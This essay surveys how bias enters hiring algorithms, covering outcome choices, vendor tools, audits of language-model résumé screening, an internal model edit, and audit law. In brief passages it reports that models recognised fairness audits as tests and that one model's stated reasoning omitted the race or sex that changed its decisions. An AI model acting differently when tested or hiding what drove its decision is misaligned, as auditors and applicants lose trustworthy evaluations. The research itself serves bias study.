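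Developers may miss skewed data partly because its results look right. In a randomised experiment by Ferman and Finamor (2025), candidates for research jobs at a large international economic organisation did a coding task in which a simple mistake led some to an expected result and others to an unexpected one. Candidates were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected. For instance, if half of those with an expected result had caught it, almost 60% of those with an unexpected result would have.

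The experiment was about coding errors, so applying it to skewed records requires a small extrapolation. An engineer who expects men to be better at maths, and whose model predicts exactly that, has little reason to check whose records the model was trained on. In this case the two explanations, prejudiced programmers and skewed data, overlap, because the engineer's expectation is a mild form of prejudice even if its only effect is to prevent a routine check.

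### What the engineers could not choose

Cowgill and colleagues' main finding depends on how skewed they made the data. They compared a difference they had created between datasets with differences that already existed between engineers. With a milder skew, data would have mattered less, and with a group of openly hostile engineers, attitudes might have mattered more. The experiment therefore can't show how much data matters relative to programmers in general, and Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of their results may be specific to its setting.

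The researchers also chose the outcome variable. All 400 engineers predicted the same maths score, for a test group that somebody else had selected. In a firm, someone would first have to decide whether maths was what the job needed, and the experiment can't measure how much bias that decision adds. It also can't measure the bias added by choosing the training data, because the researchers made and handed out the skewed file, which a manager or an engineer would have picked at a company. So the result counts against blaming engineers' attitudes, but it is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that bias enters through human choices.

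A further experiment could let the engineers choose the outcome. Researchers could give them all the same workers' sales, ratings and length of stay, ask for a tool that finds good employees, and record which outcome each engineer picked and how that choice affected the difference between men's and women's scores. Until someone runs this experiment, the best evidence on how builders choose an outcome comes from watching and interviewing them.

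### From good leads to credit scores

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, draw on six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. They describe a project for a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. CarCorp wanted to send dealers better "leads", as the trade calls such people, so that the dealers would keep buying.

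At first, people at CarCorp disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on salary, and others on whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They settled on a definition that suited their clients, which was that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed, so the data scientists said they couldn't predict whom a dealer would finance.

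CarCorp had credit scores for about 100,000 people, roughly a tenth of its leads. It had these scores only as ranges, because the law barred it from obtaining exact scores without a person's consent, and the ranges from different suppliers overlapped. According to market research and word of mouth, a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chance of getting a loan, so the business analysts suggested predicting only whether a lead's score was above 500, and the team agreed.

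This made the data easier to use, but many people were in the range from 476 to 525 and could have been on either side of the dividing line. The best models sorted them only slightly better than chance. The team tried free tax data without success, decided against paying for better data, and halted the project two months later.

The team had switched the outcome from a dealer's decision to a credit score. A model of dealers' decisions could have copied the dealers' prejudices, while a model of credit scores would have copied any errors in the scores. The switch therefore changed who might be treated unfairly, but the team made it for reasons to do with missing records and awkward ranges. Passi and Barocas conclude that people rarely have ethical questions explicitly in mind when they redefine a problem in this way. Since the project failed, it can't show which outcome would have done more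 harm.

### Flexible about meaning, strict about accuracy

Similar habits appear in other fields. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. The interviewees mostly started with the data they had and adjusted the outcome their models would predict until it seemed good enough, whereas the textbook method is to define a concept first and then collect data to fit it.

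The developers wanted an outcome that measured what they cared about, but they were willing to compromise on this to get one that was simple, cheap, usable in other places and easy to predict. One developer had considered an essay-scoring model with several outcomes, which would have measured writing better, but the team dropped the idea because the code was a nuisance to maintain. Another suggested predicting whether university applicants would reach a grade average of 3.0, because other teams had used that outcome for similar tools.

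Several were much stricter about predictive performance. One would proceed with a project only if the model scored at least 0.7 on the scale that Parasurama and Sedoc used for résumés, where guessing scores 0.5. Guerdan and colleagues think people are strict about performance because it can be expressed as a single number, while judging whether an outcome measures what it is meant to takes several kinds of evidence.

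For a hiring tool, such a rule could easily favour the worse outcome. A firm's model might score 0.8 at predicting which applicants its recruiters will interview and 0.62 at predicting who will do well two years later. With a cut-off of 0.7, the firm would reject performance as the outcome to predict and accept the recruiters' decisions, even though it wants to know about performance.

Recruiters' decisions also provide far more training data, since they cover every applicant and not only the people hired. Li and colleagues object that predicting these decisions confuses what a recruiter decided with how good the decision was. They know of no commercial hiring tool that corrects for having outcomes only for selected applicants, though researchers have developed methods to do so.

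The 15 interviewees came from Guerdan and colleagues' own professional networks, and none of them described a hiring project. The interviews are better evidence that these compromises happen than of how often employers make them.

### Forty top performers

van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, studied a hiring tool directly. They spent seven months observing its use at a multinational consumer-goods company that they call MultiCo, where more than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 trainee posts. An outside vendor supplied games that supposedly measured cognitive, social and emotional traits.

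MultiCo's HR team bought the tool to make hiring fairer. The team already removed CVs before some assessments and trained managers to notice their biases, and managers jokingly called it the "bias police". Putting this team in charge would be reassuring if builders' prejudices were the main danger.

To create the training data, the HR managers asked 40 top-performing employees, identified by their appraisal scores, and more than 350 candidates for the trainee programmes to play the games and record video interviews. The algorithm then extracted the traits of the 40 employees and gave each applicant a percentage for how well they matched. The team wanted to keep managers' biases out of hiring, but it based the standard for every applicant on managers' ratings.

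Forty people is also a very small sample. If half of them had some trait, the true share among all such employees could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

The pilot seemed to confirm the team's worries. Assessors had tended to choose extraverts, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The HR managers concluded that the assessors were biased. They may have been right, but they assumed that the appraisals were sound. The managers who wrote the appraisals could instead have undervalued extraverts, or the 40 could have been unusually quiet by chance.

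That assumption came under pressure once the tool was in use. Some managers feared that it would produce clones. Human assessors turned down candidates with match scores of 92%, and one applicant received an offer whom the algorithm would have rejected. When the analytics manager blamed the human assessors, an HR manager replied that either they or the tool could be failing. MultiCo had no independent measure of performance that could settle the matter. van den Broek and colleagues don't report how the tool affected men and women or different ethnic groups, so their study shows how a questionable outcome got chosen, but not whom it hurt. (A later three-year study of a hiring-tool vendor and its main client, van den Broek's *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2022), also identifies work on data as critical to how such tools develop.)

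### When a language model writes the code

Software increasingly makes these ordinary choices in place of a human programmer. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, asked ten language models to write code that trains a predictive model for each of seven tasks, including predicting employees' performance. The instructions listed the available facts about each person and left the language model free to use any of them.

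On average, the code used a sensitive attribute such as race, sex or age as a feature in about 88% of cases. The models chose among the columns. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of irrelevant ones such as favourite colour. When the researchers asked for simple if-then rules instead of a trained model, sensitive attributes appeared in only about 59% of cases. The gap between the two kinds of code persisted when the researchers told the models to avoid sensitive attributes.

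Bui and colleagues count each use of a sensitive attribute as bias, on the principle that a fair algorithm shouldn't consider such facts. That rule is too simple, because including sex as a feature can correct for unfair ratings when the outcome is sound. But in a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the language models' code always treated sensitive attributes as ordinary predictors and made no adjustment for fairness. Newer coding models may behave differently, as those tested were well behind the best available by late 2026.

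An employer that ran such code could score men and women with the same qualifications differently, which risks disparate treatment. This could happen without anyone deciding to use sex as a feature, if the engineer simply left the feature list unchanged.

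## Bought-in tools and general-purpose language models

Many employers buy a finished hiring tool from a vendor or ask a general-purpose language model to rate résumés, rather than training a model themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues would have a court examine the outcome variable, the training data and the candidate features, but these employers may have chosen none of them.

### What the vendor chooses and what the employer chooses

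When an employer buys a hiring tool, people still choose the outcome, training data and candidate features, but many of them work for another company. Avery and colleagues describe how one widely used tool scores recorded job interviews. The vendor supplies standard questions for each kind of job. Its software transcribes the answers, converts the text into features and predicts how experts would rate competencies such as communication and adaptability, on a scale from 0 to 5. The vendor trained the model on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. The model receives no video, sound or résumé.

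The outcome variable is therefore an expert's rating of an interview answer, and the training uses no record of job performance. An employer that buys the tool adopts this definition of a good candidate, along with any label bias in the experts' ratings.

Some vendors fit the tool to the buyer's staff. At MultiCo, the consumer-goods company, the vendor designed the games that measured applicants' traits, but the employer picked the 40 top performers whom applicants had to resemble. An employer that sends a vendor its past hiring decisions also supplies an outcome and training data, even if it considers this routine file-sharing.

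| Choice | Ready-made interview tool | Tool fitted to the employer's staff | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome variable | Vendor: experts' ratings | Employer: who counts as a top performer | Nobody need choose a hiring outcome |
| Training data | Vendor: rated interviews | Employer: its own workers' records | Developer: text, and people's preferences between answers |
| Candidate features | Vendor: words in the transcript | Vendor: traits measured by games | Employer: whatever it puts in the prompt |
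| Use | Employer: job, cut-off, who sees the scores | Employer: the same | Employer: the same, plus the model and the wording of the request |

The buyer may find it hard to check the vendor's work. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, used a different interview tool, whose vendor says it tests for bias and updates the model if it finds any. The vendor treats this method as its intellectual property, so outsiders can't tell how well it works. The American case Mobley v. Workday has raised the separate question of who is legally responsible for such a tool.

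### Field experiments with vendors' tools

For their 2026 study, Avery and colleagues advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. The vendor's tool and professional recruiters independently scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews against the same criteria.

| | All 1,019 applicants | Recruiters' top 25% | Tool's top 25% | Tool's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
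| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% | 42% |
| Underrepresented minorities (mainly Black and Hispanic) | 32% | 30% | 37% | 42% |

The recruiters' shortlist had much the same demographic makeup as the applicant pool, while the tool's had more women and minority applicants. Narrowing the tool's list from the top quarter to the top tenth, a cutoff the employer normally chooses, lowered the share of men by another 6 percentage points.

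The study has no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so nobody knows how much of these disparities is bias. The researchers looked instead at applicants' LinkedIn profiles about a year later. An applicant whom the tool scored one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. This favours the tool, but its scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role. Getting a new job also depends on another employer's decision, which may be prejudiced.

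The vendor's choice of features may explain part of the difference between the shortlists. The recruiters watched or listened to the applicants, so accents and appearance could have influenced them, while the tool used only their words. The experts who rated the training interviews may also have had different standards from these recruiters. Giving some recruiters only the transcripts would have helped separate the two explanations.

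What an employer asks applicants to do also affects the outcome before any screener runs. Of applicants who only had to confirm their interest, 85% continued, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview and 40% of those asked to record answers alone. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, but men and women continued at similar rates when there was no interview.

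Telling applicants who will evaluate them may also affect who completes the application. In the earlier experiment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci told 726 applicants for a web developer job that either AI or a hiring team would evaluate their written answers. Among those told it would be a hiring team, 52% of the women and 60% of the men completed the application. Among those told it would be AI, the women's rate was 18 percentage points higher and the men's was 13 points lower. In a related survey, women in technology expected less bias from AI than from people. But the 2026 study found no such difference between men and women when it varied who would evaluate the recordings, so employers shouldn't count on the effect.

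### Where choices remain in a language model

An employer can paste a job description and a résumé into a language model and ask for a score out of 100. The model's developer has already made many choices that affect that score.

The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, so the outcome variable at this stage isn't a hiring outcome. The training data include what people have written about engineers, nurses and people with particular names, and the model can learn associations among these occupations and names.

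In later training, the developer makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer, typically by having raters choose between two answers to the same question and training the model on their choices. The outcome used in this training is a rater's approval, though the raters may never have compared two assessments of a job applicant. Developers can also use this stage to discourage discriminatory answers.

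The employer then chooses a model, writes the prompt, decides which facts about the applicant to include and specifies the form of the answer. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested six forms of answer with four models, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a pass or fail. When a model had to choose between two résumés, their order affected its choice. The tests showed little or no bias linked to applicants' names.

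Even the wording of the job advertisement can affect a candidate's score, since the employer usually includes the advertisement in the prompt. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models that anyone can download, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. Advertisements that stressed assertive qualities lowered women's scores, and wording that hinted at excluding some groups lowered non-White candidates' scores. But the effect came mainly from labels stating the candidate's group, which real résumés rarely include.

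Nobody needs to have recorded how a worker performed, or even decided what good performance would be, at any stage. One can still define bias, but Kleinberg and colleagues' formula for splitting it into parts requires an outcome variable, g, and here there is none. An employer could supply one afterwards by comparing the model's scores with its own workers' later results. The employer would then be using the outcome variable to test the model instead of to train it, and could still choose a bad one.

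### Audits that point in different directions

Most audits of language models copy Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with fictitious résumés, changing only the name or other signs of race and sex. The two versions of a résumé then show the same qualifications, so the whole gap in how the model treats them is bias.

Jiafu An and three co-authors invented about 361,000 résumés for a study they describe in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed each model 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or White, and ran a similar test for sex. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five recent models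 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, tested models that convert a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers instead of answering questions. The closer a résumé's numbers are to the job description's, the higher it ranks. The test used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions, according to Norton (2026) in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

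| Audit | Models | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and co-authors, in VoxDev | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B | Score out of 100 | All favour women; most score Black men below White men |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to models of 2026 | Yes or no to a phone screen | GPT-3.5 Turbo favours White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9; the rest show no gap, or favour Black names by up to 3.0 and women by up to 5.8 |
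| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral | Salary estimate | Men's versions 1.0% to 2.8% higher in every model |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 | Rating, yes or no, and ranking | No reliable gap |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three models for matching texts | Similarity to the job description | White names favoured 85% of the time, women's names 11% |

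The figures in the last row come from the University of Washington, which also reports that the models never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

Later training may explain some of the disagreement. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and they suspect that training meant to correct bias went too far. Gao and colleagues suggest something similar, because the direction of the gap changed after 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no gap. The text-matching models, which favoured White men, do a different job from a chat assistant and may have had little such training. But the evidence for a change over time relies on a single model from 2023, and none of these audits tested the explanation by altering a model's training.

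Training can't be the whole explanation, because two audits of GPT-3.5 Turbo contradict each other on gender. An and co-authors found that it scored women about 0.45 points higher than men, while Gao and colleagues found that it approved men more often. The two teams may have used different releases, but they also gave the model different tasks. An and co-authors asked for a score, whereas Gao and colleagues supplied a real job posting with a short profile and required a one-word answer. The two audits' results on race are closer than they look. In An and co-authors' figures, Black women scored 0.38 points above White men, White women 0.22 above and Black men 0.30 below. Averaged over men and women, White names scored about 0.07 points higher than Black names.

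Such small gaps in score matter mainly for applicants near a cut-off. About 35% of the applicants scored at least 80. If an employer advanced all of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias would raise Black women's chances of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4.

Audits also differ in how they signal an applicant's identity. Besides changing names, Keita and colleagues included descriptions such as "empathetic" in the women's versions of résumés and "decisive" in the men's. In a smaller test on 300 résumés, they gave both versions the same descriptions. Three of the four models then estimated a higher salary for the version with a man's name, title and pronouns when prompted for an ordinary recruiter's view, but only one did when prompted for a senior expert's. So the wording of the descriptions, which an applicant can change, caused some of the original gap.

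The most reassuring result is for the newest models, where Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable gap when the models compared identical applications. When asked what the comparison had been for, however, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, and a model might answer more carefully in a test than in real use. The researchers therefore also had the models rank applicants of varying quality. The models rarely mentioned unprompted that this was a test, and there was still no reliable gap. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any difference in race or sex, but an employer can remove that advantage on average by shuffling the order.

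Audits that change only the name on a résumé do not show that the newest models are unbiased in general. If a model lowers scores for career gaps that have no effect on performance, two identical résumés with different names will lose the same number of points, and the audit will find no bias even if more women than men have such gaps.

### When AI writes the résumé

Applicants also use language models, and this creates a disparity unrelated to race or sex. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, write new summaries of the candidates in 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original without being told which was which.

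One study measured a language model's bias toward its own writing as the chance that it picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the other, after adjusting for writing quality. The major models scored 67% to 82%, which means they picked their own summary about 84% to 91% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

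The adjustment for quality matters because a better-written summary ought to win. Xu and colleagues measured style and content, and had 18 people judge some of the pairs. If those measures missed an improvement in clarity, part of the apparent bias would be a fair response to better writing. The models also received only the summaries, so the preference may be weaker when they have the whole résumé.

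Models' preferences among one another's writing are less uniform. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own summaries over Llama's, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own over other models'. A newer audit, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), had nine models each judge cover letters written by eleven models. The judges largely agreed on which writers were best, but also favoured their own writing. The audit attributes both effects to particular features of style.

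When an applicant uses a language model to write an application and the employer uses one to assess it, neither may know which model the other chose. Both choices can contribute to bias, so examining only the employer's would miss part of the cause.

### Asking for fairness and editing the model

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. The simpler one was to tell models to ignore who had written a summary, and the other was to combine each model's vote with those of smaller models. These remedies reduced the models' preference for their own writing over human writing by 17% to 63%.

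Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four prompts against race and sex bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of principles. In a simple test with only résumés, the prompts brought the gaps between groups close to zero. The researchers then kept the prompts and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates grew from 2 percentage points to 11. Across all the models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

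The gaps were hard to predict. With a description of Meta's culture, the three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning first, then returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10%. Removing every phrase about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The written reasoning didn't help to detect the problem. In 63 cases, changing the candidate's apparent race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

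Karvonen and Marks then edited the models directly. As a model processes text, it represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, v. They averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and took the difference, after some rescaling, as a direction u of length one. Next they found b, the point halfway between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model read a résumé, they replaced v with

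v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is how far v extends along u. Suppose the two groups average 5 and 1, so b is 3. A résumé at 4.6 moves by −1.6, to 3, and so does every other résumé, whatever its starting point. The parts of v at right angles to u stay as they were. The researchers made the same change for sex, and did so throughout the model.

This reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test, and usually to under 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so the researchers could apply it only to models they could download. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet would need the developer to apply it.

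The models in this study are now old. The newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested had no reliable gap, but the prompts were very plain, so the result doesn't show how the same models would behave if a page about company culture were added to the prompt.

### People who follow the recommendation

An employer might let a person make the final decision, hoping they will correct the software. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people in 1,526 rounds of résumé screening. Each round showed five candidates for one job: two White men, two similarly qualified men from one other racial group, and a fifth candidate who was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to pick three, so anyone who ignored the fifth had to pick more from one group than the other. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves to control how biased the recommendations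 were.

The table shows the chance that participants picked more White candidates for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | White share of recommendations | Participants who favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only candidates from the other group | 0% | 9% |

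The researchers set the moderate level of bias by running text-matching models like those in Wilson and Caliskan's audit. People reproduced that bias almost exactly, and even those who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by some of them.

The experiment probably overstates how far people will follow bad advice. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to choose among them. In real screening, a biased tool will sometimes recommend someone visibly worse, which gives a reviewer a reason to disagree. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, many with little or no hiring experience, rather than the recruiters mentioned in Norton's headline.

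People's readiness to follow a tool can also reduce bias. In a second experiment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci had technology professionals evaluate the web developer applications. Evaluators who saw the applicants' names scored women substantially lower than men. The gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names, and also when they showed the names along with the AI's scores. Together with the change in who applied, using AI raised women's share at the 90th percentile of evaluated applicants by 160%. A human reviewer is therefore a weak check on a biased tool, and may introduce more bias than the tool when the tool is sound.

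### From the employer's choices to the developer's

Kleinberg and colleagues' argument applies to a vendor's tool with little change. Somebody chose experts' ratings as the outcome and transcripts as the features, and an examiner with access to the vendor's files could try alternatives. However, the choices are divided between two companies, and perhaps neither has a complete record of them.

A language model is harder to examine than the screener in the imaginary trial. The experts in that trial could change the outcome variable and retrain the screener, but a language model has no hiring outcome to replace, and few employers could afford to repeat its training. The experts could still run the model with different names, prompts and résumés, as these audits do. That is half of Kleinberg and colleagues' method. The other half is tracing a gap back to what people gave the trainer, which mostly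 can't be done with a language model.

The experiments with prompts support the claim that human choices affect bias, since adding a company description to the same model created a large gap. But they also give reason to doubt that an examiner could recognise a harmful choice just by reading it. It is easy to see why training on hours at work might disadvantage women. It would have been hard to predict from Meta's account of its culture that including it would produce a racial gap of 6 to 9 points, or that the gap would disappear when the model gave an explanation.

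Karvonen and Marks's edit also weakens the case for examining a model's inputs and leaving its internals alone, because changing the internals helped where better instructions had failed. But the edit doesn't show that the bias began inside the model, because it removes information about race from the model's calculations whether that information came from the original training text, later training or the prompt.

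The developer's choices are therefore the most likely source of the gaps that remain when the prompt is held fixed. This is a reasonable extension of the argument, but it still lacks the kind of evidence Obermeyer and colleagues got by changing the outcome variable and retraining the hospital model. Some developers publish a model both before and after its training on human preferences. Researchers could give both versions the same paired résumés and compare the probabilities they assign to "yes" and "no". If the gap changed direction between the versions, the later training would be responsible. To find out which choice in that training caused the change, researchers would need to train two models from the same starting point on different sets of preferences.

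## Checking the choices: records, audits and discrimination law

If bias enters through people's choices, someone has to be able to examine those choices afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to make firms store every component of a hiring tool and open it to inspection: the training data, the outcome variable, the candidate features, the training procedure and the finished screener. They warn that without such safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect.

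An examiner needs the whole dataset, including any columns the builders left out, because the screener alone can't show how the scores would differ if the builders had predicted a different outcome.

### What an examiner would do with the files

Kleinberg and colleagues propose comparing each choice with a benchmark. For the outcome variable, the benchmark is whatever else the firm recorded about its workers. In the imaginary trial, for example, the experts compared first-year sales with two-year sales.

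For candidate features, the benchmark is what other firms in the industry collect. The idea is that some employers don't discriminate, so a firm with an unusual list of features deserves a closer look. This is the weakest of the comparisons, because firms seldom publish their feature lists and a whole industry can make the same bad choices. A firm that refuses to ask about criminal records may also look fairer than a rival that collects them in detail, although such refusals can hurt Black applicants, as noted earlier.

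The benchmark for the training data is the firm's full list of past applicants and workers, along with the wider population and other datasets. Suppose a firm has employed 240 saleswomen but put only 60 of them in the training file. Those 60 averaged 6 sales a month, and the other 180 averaged 8. The average for all 240 is 7.5, so the file understates women's average sales by 1.5 a month, which nobody could discover from the file alone.

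None of these comparisons proves discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues treat an unusual choice as suggestive evidence that might oblige the firm to justify the choice.

They also describe a test for catching a builder who deliberately trains a screener badly. An outside examiner trains a new screener on the same files and checks whether it predicts much better. Suppose each screener picks 100 people from a set of past workers whose records nobody used in training. The firm's picks averaged 8.1 sales and included 15 women, while the examiner's averaged 9 and included 38. This would show that the firm trained its screener poorly and that it picked fewer women as a result, but not whether the firm did so on purpose.

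A cleverer builder could pass this test by training 100 versions of the screener with different random seeds and keeping the accurate one that picks the fewest women. This is possible because many equally accurate screeners can differ in whom they select. The examiner's screener would then predict no better than the firm's, so the firm would pass. To catch this, the examiner would also have to train a few hundred versions and check whether the number of women the firm's screener picks is at the edge of their range.

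In the last test, an examiner invents a dataset in which Black applicants are more productive than white ones on average and feeds it to the trainer. If the resulting screener still hires white applicants at far higher rates, Kleinberg and colleagues would suspect that someone has hidden something in the training code. The test works only if the hidden code also affects the invented records, and code that depends on the firm's own job titles might not.

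### The four-fifths rule

Most audits are much simpler. They compare the share of each group that a tool selects. The usual test comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. The auditor divides the disadvantaged group's selection rate by the advantaged group's, and a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

The invented firm whose score gap was split into parts earlier shows how the rule works. With a cut-off of 70, its screener selected 50% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group:

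40% / 50% = 0.80

The firm narrowly passes. With a cut-off of 80, the rates are 40% and 8%, a ratio of 0.20, and the firm fails badly. The screener and the 6-point bias in its average scores are the same in both cases.

Many vendors and software toolkits treat the ratio as a test of legal compliance. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that it has never been a rule of law. The agencies meant it as a rough guide to which employers to investigate, and courts have generally declined to treat it as decisive. A ratio above or below 0.8 therefore doesn't settle whether an employer is liable for disparate impact.

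The rule also flags some harmless differences and misses larger ones. The last two rows below use Raghavan and Kim's figures for white and Black applicants.

| Selection rates | Ratio | Result | Difference per 1,000 disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | Pass | 100 |
| 40% and 8% | 0.20 | Fail | 320 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | Fail | 5 |
| 90% and 73% | 0.81 | Pass | 170 |

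A very selective employer can fail over a difference of five people in a thousand, while a less selective one can pass with a difference 34 times as large. The results don't show which employer has the better reason for its decisions.

The ratio of hiring rates is also unreliable when numbers are small. If a firm hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67. Hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the gap and suggest discrimination against men. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has the same ratio and much stronger evidence against it, though a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. Courts therefore look at statistical significance as well. But significance depends on the amount of data, so a test can miss serious discrimination by a small employer and flag trivial differences at a very large one.

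Raghavan and Kim's deeper objection is that comparisons of selection rates ignore whether the tool's predictions are accurate, so a tool that picks people at random will pass. However, ignoring accuracy has an advantage, because a mismeasured outcome can't distort the comparison. A screener trained on unfair ratings of women can pass an accuracy test based on those ratings, but a comparison of selection rates will still show its low selection rate for women.

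So they would keep the comparison and require three further measurements before an employer uses a tool: overall accuracy, accuracy within each group, and calibration, which is whether people from different groups who got the same score went on to perform equally well. Checking calibration would have exposed the problem at the sales firm whose managers gave every woman the lowest rating. Without a column for sex, its model scored all the low-rated workers at 7.3, but the men among them sold 6 a month and the women sold 8. However, the result of a calibration check depends on the outcome used. The hospital tool that predicted costs was about equally well calibrated for Black and white patients when judged on costs, but badly calibrated when judged on illness.

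These measurements are another reason to keep the training data. An auditor can't make them on a tool's live decisions, because rejected applicants leave no record of performance. The builder's own files may be the only place to check accuracy, though they usually have selective labels too.

An audit's result also depends on which people are in the test data. Suppose a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.67. The firm adds 10 very strong Black candidates to the test data, and the tool picks all of them. The rate for Black applicants rises to 30 out of 110, or 27%, and the ratio rises to 0.91, but real applicants gain nothing. Raghavan and Kim conclude that passing an audit should never protect a firm from a later lawsuit, because immunity would give firms a strong reason to choose test data that makes their tools look fair.

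They also describe a common routine in which developers compare selection rates, remove features that contribute to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat this until it passes. The routine does not require anyone to reconsider the outcome variable, even when the outcome is what made those features useful.

### New York City's audit law

New York City requires such audits under Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

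The auditor calculates selection rates, or rates of above-median scores, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' rates, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. The required calculations leave out age and disability. Employers must tell applicants which characteristics the tool assesses and, on request, what type of data it collects and from where. These disclosures give some information about the candidate features, but the auditor doesn't have to ask what the model predicts or whose records it was trained on.

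Few employers seem to have complied even with this. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law applies only to tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Where the students found no report, the employer may have ignored the law, had no such tool or decided that its tool didn't count.

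The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received hardly any. Staff on the city's information line misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation for each day. These could be serious for a persistent offender, but they apply only if someone detects the violation.

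### Laws that reach the design choices

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to what Kleinberg and colleagues propose. It treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Under Article 10, the provider, which is usually the vendor but can be an employer that builds its own tool, must consider certain things when managing its data. These include the relevant design choices, the origin of the data, possible biases, and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. Someone who trains a screener on supervisors' ratings assumes that the ratings measure good work, so this duty covers label bias, although the Act doesn't use the term.

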